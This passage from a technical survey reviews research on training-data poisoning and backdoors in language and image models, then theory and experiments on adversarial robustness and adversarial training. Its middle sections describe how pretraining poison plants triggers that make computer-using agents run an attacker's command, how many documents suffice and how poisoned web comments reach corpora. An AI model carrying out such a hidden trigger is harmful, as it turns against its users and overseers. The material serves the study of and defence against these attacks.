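Seddik and Seddik then studied a model that responds to the square of one learned feature, assuming that training aligns this feature with the trigger. The learned weight and the response to the trigger now both grow with α², so the effect is proportional to πα⁴. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs changes by at most order π², which is very small when little of the data is poisoned. In experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets, neural networks that learned their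 own features also needed weaker triggers than networks with fixed features.

Seddik and Seddik present their theory as consistent with the near-constant number of documents, but it does not predict that number. If the clean data grow 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, π falls to about a twentieth of its original value. The trigger must then become about 4.5 times as strong in the linear model and 2.1 times as strong in the other. This requirement may not apply to a rare phrase in text, because ordinary documents contain almost no competing examples of it.

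A trigger's effectiveness also depends on its direction. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed regularised linear models with a fixed ratio of parameters to examples. For squared loss, they proved that the most effective trigger of a given strength points in the direction in which the data vary least. The extreme case is a direction in which the data do not vary at all. Experiments with logistic regression and the image classifier ResNet-18 gave results consistent with the proof.

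They also found that a stronger trigger in the training data can weaken the attack if the trigger available at test time has a fixed strength, as a sticker on a road sign does. In the two-point example, a training trigger of 1 gives the widest-margin classifier weights of (1, 2), and a test trigger of 1 changes the score of (−1, 0) from −1 to 1. With a training trigger of 10, the weights are (1, 0.2), and the same test trigger raises the score only to −0.8, so the attack fails. Very weak training triggers also fail in a regularised model, because fitting them would take a large weight. An intermediate strength therefore works best. In the experiments of Flynn and colleagues, accuracy on clean images rose as the training trigger became stronger, since the model could fit the poisoned examples with less distortion.

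### Poisoning a subgroup

An attacker can also target inputs that already occur in real data, without using a trigger. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker changes the training labels for one group, such as comments that mention a particular religion, so that the model makes errors on that group but remains accurate elsewhere. Clean examples from the group counteract the poisoned ones, so the attack's success depends partly on what share of the group is poisoned.

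*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,626 such attacks on models for census-style records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. When the researchers flipped two-thirds of the target group's labels, the largest models lost more accuracy on that group than the smallest. The average loss was 89% greater on the records, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs.

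Model size mattered mainly for medium-sized groups. For one group of 314 non-toxic comments labelled as mentioning Buddhists, the attack lowered the accuracy of BERT Tiny, a very small language model, by only 2 percentage points, but lowered that of the larger BERT Medium by 82. A larger model can bend its decision boundary around the poisoned group, whereas a small model's boundary is rigid and correctly labelled comments from neighbouring groups help to hold it in place.

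For large groups of comments, the poison made up enough of the training set to move every model's boundary, and the models' losses differed by only about 2 points. The smallest groups were hardly affected, with average losses of 4 points on comments and 9 on photographs. This is surprising if one expects larger models to memorise every rare case. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models did not generalise from a few poisoned examples to the rest of the group. A model can memorise a wrong label for one comment without changing how it treats similar comments.

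These results support a link between spare capacity and vulnerability but do not show that it holds for all models. Gupta and colleagues note that an earlier backdoor study by Bowen and colleagues also found larger language models more vulnerable, except in the Gemma 2 family.

### From a web page into a model

Text published on the web may never reach a model's training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text added to public comment sections would do so. Of the crawled pages they sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9% of the added comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the later filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that about 0.13% of all crawled pages would carry an added comment into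 the training set.

At that rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. The estimate comes from one openly published filtering process and from simulated comments, since posting real ones could have harmed the sites. It may overstate the risk where websites block automated posting. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, this removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the poison that made false or slanted claims.

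Graf and colleagues then trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens to favour one brand over a competitor, and afterwards fine-tuned the models on clean instructions. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the rate at which models preferred the favoured brand.

| Parameters | Effect before fine-tuning | Effect after fine-tuning | Share remaining |
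|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The initial effect was about the same at every model size, but the larger models lost more of it. The effect was a general preference with no trigger, so the result may not apply to backdoors.

### What survives later training

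Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor slowly faded when they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training, with no clear pattern across the three mixtures they tried. They tested only simple behaviours and did not do the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

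In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and a full training process. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger.

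The researchers tried two triggers. One was an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's request, and the other was a rare string of symbols placed in text the agent reads. The table shows results for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. Each figure is the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | File path | Rare string |
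|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of clean models. The backdoor rarely worked right after pre-training, because the models had not yet learned the format of agent conversations. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, which made the backdoor work more often. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after that stage and 91.3% after preference training.

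Poisoned documents that described the behaviour in ordinary prose worked much better than documents that showed it in sample conversations. With the file path and the largest model, the documents with sample conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than an association the model has learned as a fact.

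Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but every model trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones also had fewer training tokens per parameter. The results don't show which difference made them more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues kept tokens per parameter constant and found that larger models retained less of the poison's effect. The comparison is imperfect, though, because they measured a preference in smaller models and fine-tuned them differently. A trigger that never appears in clean fine-tuning data may be harder to unlearn than a preference that affects ordinary answers.

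A small number of documents was also much less effective for this behaviour. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005% of tokens, or 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. This poison totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make models produce gibberish. The exact figures are unreliable because this was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command on only 0.8% of prompts containing the string.

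In other cases, later training can remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning that worked more than 90% of the time with 2% of the examples poisoned. After clean preference training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gave responses of similar quality with and without the trigger. The same general method had left the agents' backdoor almost unchanged. The two studies differ in both the stage at which the poison enters and what the backdoor does, so they do not show which difference explains the contrasting results.

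### Damage to ordinary performance

Backdoor attacks aim to leave ordinary performance intact, but poison can also make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage depends on the share ε of poisoned tokens. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

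damage ≈ C × εᵃ

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. Cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth if a is 2, but only to a tenth if a is 0.5.

If the loss varies smoothly, one would expect a to be 2. A small share of poison then moves the trained parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, this raises it in proportion to ε². But the fitted exponents were generally not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

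Halder and colleagues solved a linear regression model with some very large clean examples to explain how other exponents can arise. The probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. The learner limits each example's influence with a cap τ. Raising the cap preserves more information from large clean examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence. The attacker's examples grow with the cap, and the learner chooses the best cap for each ε.

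When the number of parameters per training example stays fixed, each parameter depends on only a few examples. A single poisoned example can therefore dominate a parameter and cause a squared error of about τ². Only a share of parameters proportional to ε is affected. Leaving out constants,

damage = τ^(−q) + ετ²

The first term is the cost of capping clean examples. The best cap is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), which gives a = q/(q + 2).

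With far more examples than parameters, every parameter receives some poison, but clean examples dilute it. The poison shifts each parameter by about ετ, and the damage is the square of the combined shift:

damage = (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)²

The best cap is now proportional to ε^(−1/q), and a = 2 − 2/q. For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 at a fixed ratio of parameters to examples and 1 with ample data. Cutting the poison to a hundredth therefore cuts the damage to a tenth at a fixed ratio and to a hundredth with ample data. Simulations matched both exponents and showed a gradual change from one to the other as the ratio varied.

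When q is above about 1.24, the exponent is smaller at a fixed ratio, so small amounts of poison do relatively more harm at a fixed ratio, and below that value they do relatively less. The order of the limits also matters, because even with a great deal of data per parameter, a small enough share of poison reaches so few parameters that the fixed-ratio exponent applies.

The link to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, because the model has not yet learned in directions where the loss is nearly flat. They found some evidence for the required distribution of such directions in a 168-million-parameter model, but the argument also assumes that training lasts about the right amount of time. The theory concerns average performance on clean text and does not predict whether a backdoor will work. A few hundred documents can plant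 a trigger without noticeably raising perplexity on ordinary text.

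## How many examples and parameters robustness to small input changes requires

An attacker who cannot influence training can still alter the inputs to a finished model. For some kinds of data, a model needs far more training examples to resist such changes than to be accurate on unaltered inputs. Under certain conditions, it also needs far more parameters to resist them.

### Robust error and the sum of many tiny changes

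Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define robust error as the probability that the classifier mislabels at least one permitted alteration of a random example. They permit any change of at most ε to each coordinate of the input. If an image's pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, an attacker can make every pixel up to 0.1 lighter or darker. When ε is 0, robust error equals ordinary error.

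A linear classifier predicts the positive class if its score, the weighted sum of the coordinates, is above zero. To attack a positive example, the attacker lowers every coordinate that has a positive weight by ε and raises every coordinate that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

and the classifier resists the attack only if the original score was higher than this. With 10,000 coordinates and weights of 1 or −1, changes of 0.01 lower the score by 100. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 1.

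### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes of normally distributed data, one centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ. The noise is large compared with any single coordinate of θ, but a classifier can average it out over many coordinates.

Suppose θ has 10,000 coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate of an example has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies one example by its label (1 or −1) and uses the result as the weights. New positive examples then score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But its weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 41,000. An attacker who changes each coordinate by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, lowers the score by about 10,200 and makes the classifier wrong on more than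 half of examples. If the learner averages five examples, the noise in the weights partly cancels and their absolute values add up to only about 19,600. The same attack then lowers the score by about 4,900, and the classifier is again almost never wrong.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robust accuracy, for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For a fixed ε, if the number of coordinates d rises 100-fold, and the noise rises just enough that one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy, the number of examples that suffices for robust accuracy rises tenfold. They also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any method's expected robust error is close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

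The proof uses the best estimate of θ that anyone could make from the training data. With few examples, this estimate has small coordinates. If they are all below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The two altered classes then look identical to anyone who has only the training data. The same two changes therefore work against every classifier trained on those examples, so a larger model or a better training method cannot help.

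In their binary model, by contrast, one example can be enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. Each coordinate is exactly 1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time, say 60%. With 10,000 coordinates, a linear classifier learned from one example is accurate on unchanged inputs. But it gives new positive examples an average score of about 400, and changes of 0.04 to each coordinate are enough to cancel that. Rounding every coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 before classifying removes any change smaller than 1, which makes the classifier robust without more examples. Without rounding, no linear classifier can resist changes above 0.3 in this case, however many examples it learns from.

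Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so they resemble the binary model. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed rounding layer to a network, it needed far fewer digit images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They also trained networks on subsets of three image datasets and found that reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

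### The law of robustness

None of these results involve the parameter count. Bubeck and Sellke related the number of parameters to smoothness, measured by the Lipschitz constant L, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Moving an input by a distance δ changes the output by at most Lδ, so if L is 4, inputs with outputs of 1 and −1 are at least half a unit apart.

They consider n examples in d dimensions, with inputs of length about 1 and noisy labels between −1 and 1. The noise has variance σ², the unavoidable error on new data. Suppose a model with p parameters has a training error of σ² − a, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it must with high probability have

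L ≥ (a/σ) × √(nd/p)

The table applies √(nd/p) to MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. The last column is the greatest distance that such a Lipschitz constant can guarantee between an input with output 1 and an input with output −1. For comparison, two random inputs of length 1 are typically about 1.4 apart.

| Parameters | Minimum Lipschitz constant | Guaranteed distance |
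|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (n) | 28 | 0.07 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 | 0.23 |
| 4.7 million | 3.2 | 0.63 |
| 47 million (nd) | 1 | 2 |

A smooth fit therefore takes about d times as many parameters as the classical count of one per example.

The proof relies on a property of many high-dimensional distributions called isoperimetry. For a function with Lipschitz constant L and a random input x,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

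where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With 784 dimensions and c = 1, a function with L = 1 strays from its average by 1 or more with a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. With L = 28 the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing.

Now suppose that the labels are coin tosses between 1 and −1. A function chosen before seeing the data has an average at least 1 away from one of the two labels, and about half the examples have that label. Ignoring constants, the function fits each of those examples with probability at most exp(−d/L²), and all of them with probability at most exp(−nd/L²). If the model can represent N different functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N exp(−nd/L²), by a union bound. A fit is therefore unlikely unless ln N is at least about nd/L². For parameters of limited size and precision, ln N is roughly proportional to p, and rearranging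 gives the law.

The argument is essentially a count of bits. Choosing a function that fits n random two-way labels takes n bits, but if the function must also be smooth, it takes on the order of nd bits. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough by constructing a function with a smooth bump of the right height around each training input. This function needs d numbers for the position of each input and one for its label, or 47.1 million parameters for MNIST.

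The law of robustness requires parameters of limited size, because a single number with unlimited digits could index every possible function. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that violates the law in this way. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation cannot violate it. Each unit in such a network puts a crease in the function. Creases in different places cannot cancel, so a smooth function can have only gentle creases, however large the weights. A smooth fit therefore takes about one unit per example, up to a logarithmic factor.

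The law concerns scaling more than exact thresholds. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with explicit constants, in which the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most √(nd/p)/512. For a model with 60,000 parameters fitted to MNIST, that bound is below 0.06, which is too low to rule out even a very smooth fit.

### The comparison with handwritten digits

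In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured how network size affects robustness on MNIST. They started with a tiny network and repeatedly doubled its width. They trained each size on ordinary images, on images altered by a one-step attack, and on images altered by a stronger attack that takes many small steps to raise the loss. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

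The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when Mądry and colleagues trained them against the strong attack, the networks gave every image the same label. A boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side can be much more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves, and these networks underfitted because they were too small to represent it.

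Bubeck and Sellke read these results as showing that robust test accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at around 3 million. To compare this with the law, they replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. The law then gives a requirement of roughly 1 million to 10 million parameters, which they concluded was far more accurate than the classical count of one parameter per example.

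That conclusion depends on which point in the experiment counts as success. The jump occurs at 200,000 parameters, which is about three times the number of images and less than a quarter of the law's lowest estimate. Only the later rise to 95% occurs at a parameter count within the law's range. MNIST is also an unusual test, because rounding the pixels to black or white makes robustness much easier, and Schmidt and colleagues cite evidence that robust networks learn to round them.

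Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative" and list several reasons:

- The effective dimension is uncertain. Published estimates are slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, but data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions.
- It is unclear what counts as label noise in MNIST. They tentatively use the error rate of reasonably good ordinary models, a couple of percent.
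- The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiment measured robust accuracy on test images.
- The law measures changes by ordinary straight-line distance, whereas the experiment limited the change to each pixel.

They also note that the law is about predicting numbers with squared error, not about choosing a class.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The paper multiplied 14 million images by an effective dimension about a hundredth of the 200,000 numbers in each image. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the paper suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because these networks were too small. However, the same calculation gives only 560 million parameters with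 the published dimension of 40, and the usual ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images, not 14 million. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show that the networks were too small.

### Noise and the shape of the data

Without noise in the labels, the true rule might be smooth and need few parameters, so the law would not apply. It also does not apply if training stops once the model's error reaches the noise level, so Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping early could avoid the need for a large model.

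Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, dropped the noise assumption and studied how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any set of n labelled points and give the same answer everywhere within a certain radius of each point. The number depends on ρ, the radius divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. When ρ is tiny, a robust fit needs only the roughly √n parameters that an ordinary fit needs. For larger ρ, some datasets in d dimensions require at least ρ² × min(n − 1, d) units in the first layer. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions and ρ = 0.5, this means 196 units with about 154,000 weights. The paper's best construction uses on the order of nd²ρ⁴ parameters, or 2.3 billion here, so the true requirement is still very uncertain.

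The factor d in the law comes from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound for all data within a ball of radius 1, with √(n/p) in place of √(nd/p). They conclude that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough in general. But this weaker bound does not show that so few parameters are enough for any particular dataset, and the stronger bound still holds for isoperimetric data.

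Wu and colleagues also proved that L must be at least proportional to n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. When many examples lie in a space with few dimensions, some with different noisy labels are close together, so any function that fits them has to be steep. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is only 1.01 in 784 dimensions but 3.0 in ten. If the images vary in only about ten ways, adding parameters may therefore never make an exact fit to noisy labels very smooth.

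Peter tested how much of the isoperimetry assumption the law needs. Some natural distributions produce extreme values too often to satisfy it, such as those in which each coordinate follows a Laplace distribution. Peter proved that the law still holds for many of these if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. A smooth fit in 784 dimensions would require far more parameters than that. Beyond the limit, the proved bound is only about n√d/p. For MNIST, this bound falls to 1 at about 1.7 million parameters, while the law's bound falls to 1 at 47 million. For some of these distributions and extremely large models, no stronger bound is possible.

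### From regression to classification

The Lipschitz constant of a classifier's score can be a misleading measure of robustness. Dividing every score by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller but changes no prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measured the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They proved a similar law under isoperimetry, for finite sets of classifiers and tasks on which every classifier in the set makes some errors. If a classifier has about one parameter per example and its training error is below the lowest achievable error, this distance is at most on the order of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.04 in 784 dimensions. Keeping the distance from shrinking as the dimension grows requires on the order of nd parameters for n examples. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10,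 both the distance and test accuracy grew with network width.

von Berg and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why large language models generalise, since they believe these models have enough capacity to bring their training loss close to zero. But a model whose training data far exceed its capacity cannot fit all the noise in them, so the law does not apply to its pre-training. It could still apply when developers fine-tune such a model on a small dataset.

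### Why size is necessary but not sufficient

A smooth fit to the training data does not ensure robust accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem, which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, partly addressed. If an attacker can move each input by a distance r, they showed that

robust training error ≤ (√(training error) + Lr)²

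For example, if a function with L = 1 fits every label exactly and r is 0.1, its robust training error is at most 0.01. If the label noise has variance 0.25, the error on new data is at least 0.25, with or without an attack. A sufficiently smooth fit to noisy labels therefore leaves a gap between robust training error and robust test error. The bounds of More and colleagues do not depend directly on the number of parameters.

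The same inequality holds for test data, so a smooth function with low ordinary test error also has low robust test error. But adding parameters does not guarantee low ordinary test error. Bubeck and Sellke's function made of bumps is smooth, fits every training label and has about nd parameters. Each bump extends a distance of 1 from its training input, and in high dimensions a new random input is about 1.4 away from every training input. The function therefore outputs 0 for almost every new input.

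Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that models with random features remain sensitive to small input changes at every size, while some models based on neural tangent kernels, which approximate wide networks, become robust at around nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension.

Experiments also show that size alone does not make a neural network robust. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that, with ordinary training, robustness was highest at an intermediate network size. With adversarial training, robustness kept rising up to the largest networks tested, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), larger networks resisted simple gradient-based attacks better, apparently because their gradients were smaller, but a stronger optimisation-based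 attack still defeated them. Testing with only weak attacks can therefore make a larger network look more robust than it is.

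## Adversarial training: overfitting, wrong labels and scale

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against small input changes. It trains a model on inputs that an attack has altered to cause errors, so that the model learns to classify them correctly too. It takes more data and a larger model than ordinary training, and it can overfit where ordinary training would not.

### The training loop

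Instead of the average loss on the training examples, adversarial training lowers the average of the highest losses that an attacker could cause:

minimise the average over training examples of [max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

Here x is an input, y is its label and δ is any permitted change. Finding the worst δ is impractical for a large network, so the training program searches for one that gives a high loss. It starts with a small random change to each image and calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value. It moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value past the permitted limit to that limit. It repeats the calculation and the step several times, then updates the parameters on the altered images with their original labels. The updated model has different weaknesses, so the program has to search again each time it uses an image.

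On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let each colour value (0 to 255) change by up to 8. A typical search takes ten steps of size 2, enough to cross the whole permitted range. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with this search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

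A model's measured robust accuracy depends on how strong the attack is. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports models that classified 51% of images correctly under a 50-step attack but only 42% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

Some adversarial training methods save time by using a one-step attack. They can fail suddenly during training, leaving a model that resists the one-step attack but almost no stronger one, while its accuracy on unaltered images stays high. With changes of up to 12, one method in the same paper produced classifiers that got 80% of unaltered images right and none under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong fast method that collapsed in half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%.

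### The demand on capacity and data

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training failed completely on their smallest networks, which had too little capacity. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can also require many more training examples than ordinary accuracy does.

Adversarial training can also prevent larger networks from fitting their training images. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) compared ResNet-50 classifiers trained with and without it. The ordinary classifier got 99.98% of its training images and 95.25% of test images right, so the network had ample capacity to fit the unaltered training images. The classifier trained against changes with a straight-line (L2) length of up to 1 got only 86.03% of the unaltered training images and 81.62% of the unaltered test images right.

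*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models of the same architecture. The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 divides the same number of images among ten times as many classes, so having fewer examples per class may explain part of the larger loss.

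### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers can usually train long after they fit every training example without getting worse on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained classifiers often get worse on adversarially perturbed test images as training continues, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the hundredth pass through the data, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the updates. It then rose to 51.4%, while robust training error kept falling.

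The same thing happened on three other image datasets. When Rice and colleagues continued training a published ImageNet model, its robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Reducing the update size more gradually smoothed the error curves, but the error still rose, and its lowest point was higher than before.

These findings cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. TRADES, a newer training method, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over basic adversarial training. But that result came from a model saved partway through training, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Basic adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 42.3% against the same attack.

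Choosing the stopping point by test error gives an unfair advantage, so they also tried choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images. That worked almost as well. The table compares early stopping with other remedies on a smaller network. The "best" column gives the lowest robust test error at any point in training.

| Remedy | Robust test error at the end | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
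| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Blanking out random patches of images | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Blending pairs of images and their labels | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Adding 500,000 images labelled by another model | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Only combining the extra images with early stopping clearly worked better than early stopping alone. With the extra images but no early stopping, the error varied widely from one pass to the next but did not rise steadily. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) also found that robust overfitting disappeared with 500,000 extra images, ten times the size of the original training set. In its runs without them, accuracy on unaltered test images kept improving while robust accuracy fell, so a developer who measured only accuracy on unaltered images would have missed the overfitting.

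Shrinking the network does not help, although the benefit of extra data suggests that the model has too much capacity for its data. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths. Robust test error rose late in training for all of them, but the wider networks had a lower best error. Final error followed a double descent curve as width increased. Training longer and adding parameters can both be described as increasing a model's complexity, but here they had opposite effects.

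### Wrong labels that a model has fitted

A model that fits a wrong label gives the wrong answer for that training example, and often for a small region around it. Ordinary test inputs may rarely fall in that region, but an attacker can move an input into it.

Sanyal and colleagues proved that a few wrong labels can expose nearly all inputs in this way. Suppose the data form 100 equally common clusters, the inputs in each cluster share a true label, and the attacker can move an input to any other point in its cluster. If a cluster contains one wrongly labelled training example and the model fits that label, the attacker can make the model misclassify every input in that cluster. With 1% of labels wrong, about 10% of the clusters contain a wrong label after 1,000 training examples and about 63% after 10,000. With 76,000 examples, there is a 95% chance that every cluster contains one.

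The model may still be right on every ordinary test input, if it errs only at the wrongly labelled points. More data with the same rate of wrong labels makes the weakness worse. The theorem applies to any model that fits the training labels exactly, whatever its size. However, it assumes that the data forms natural clusters no wider than the attacker's permitted change, and this may not be true of real photographs.

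Linear regression models that overfit benignly are also vulnerable to attack. In the earlier example with 1,000 training examples and a million weak directions, fitting the label noise typically shifts the prediction for a new input by only about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, σ. But the weight changes that fit the noise form a vector of length about 10σ. An attacker who moves an input by 0.1 in the direction of that vector, about 2% of the input's length, shifts the prediction by about σ. Natural inputs vary very little in that direction, so ordinary test error hardly reflects the weakness.

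Bubeck and Sellke's later law of robustness suggests that a model with enough parameters could fit the noise more smoothly. This is compatible with Sanyal and colleagues' result because the two describe different data. In the law's high-dimensional setting, training examples are typically far enough apart for a smooth function to fit their different labels. In Sanyal and colleagues' clusters, an attacker can reach the mislabelled examples however smoothly the model fits them.

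A model that cannot fit wrong labels can be safer from attack. Sanyal and colleagues constructed data in which each input lies close to a whole number, and the true label depends on whether the sum of certain binary digits of that number is odd or even. A model restricted to such rules cannot fit scattered wrong labels, so it learns the majority label for each number and resists attack. A model that can assign labels to arbitrary intervals can fit every wrong label with a tiny interval and still have no ordinary test error, but any such model that fits all the labels errs on at least 10% of inputs under attack.

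One experiment used a dataset of noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, with some of the labels flipped. When the random pixel noise was weak, the copies were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it stayed robust. When the noise was strong, the network used it to tell the copies apart and fitted every label. For a range of wrong-label rates, error under attack then rose sharply while ordinary test error stayed near zero. The successful attacks mostly moved images close to wrongly labelled training examples in the network's internal representation.

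The network fitted the correct labels first. After 20 training iterations it had learned a good boundary and had few adversarial examples, but by iteration 160 it had also fitted the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples. This may be one reason early stopping helps, although Rice and colleagues did not test whether wrong labels caused the robust overfitting in their experiments.

Adversarial training discourages a model from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted all the training labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted most of the random labels.

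Adversarial training also fails to fit some rare examples whose labels are correct. The CIFAR-10 training images that adversarially trained models misclassified had higher memorisation scores, as Feldman defines them, than the average for their class. Some closely resembled test images that the adversarially trained model also misclassified but the ordinary model classified correctly. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from failing to memorise unusual examples. Under Feldman's theory, a classifier may need to memorise such examples to be accurate.

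Sanyal and colleagues argue that removing wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust, because ordinary training also tends to produce simple boundaries that pass too close to the data. More detailed labels helped. They trained a network to distinguish all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then merged its answers into broader categories. It resisted attacks better than a network trained only on the broad categories, with the same images and almost the same number of parameters. They also warn that an attacker could add wrong labels to a dataset, making models easier to fool without lowering their test accuracy.

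### How robustness scales in image classifiers

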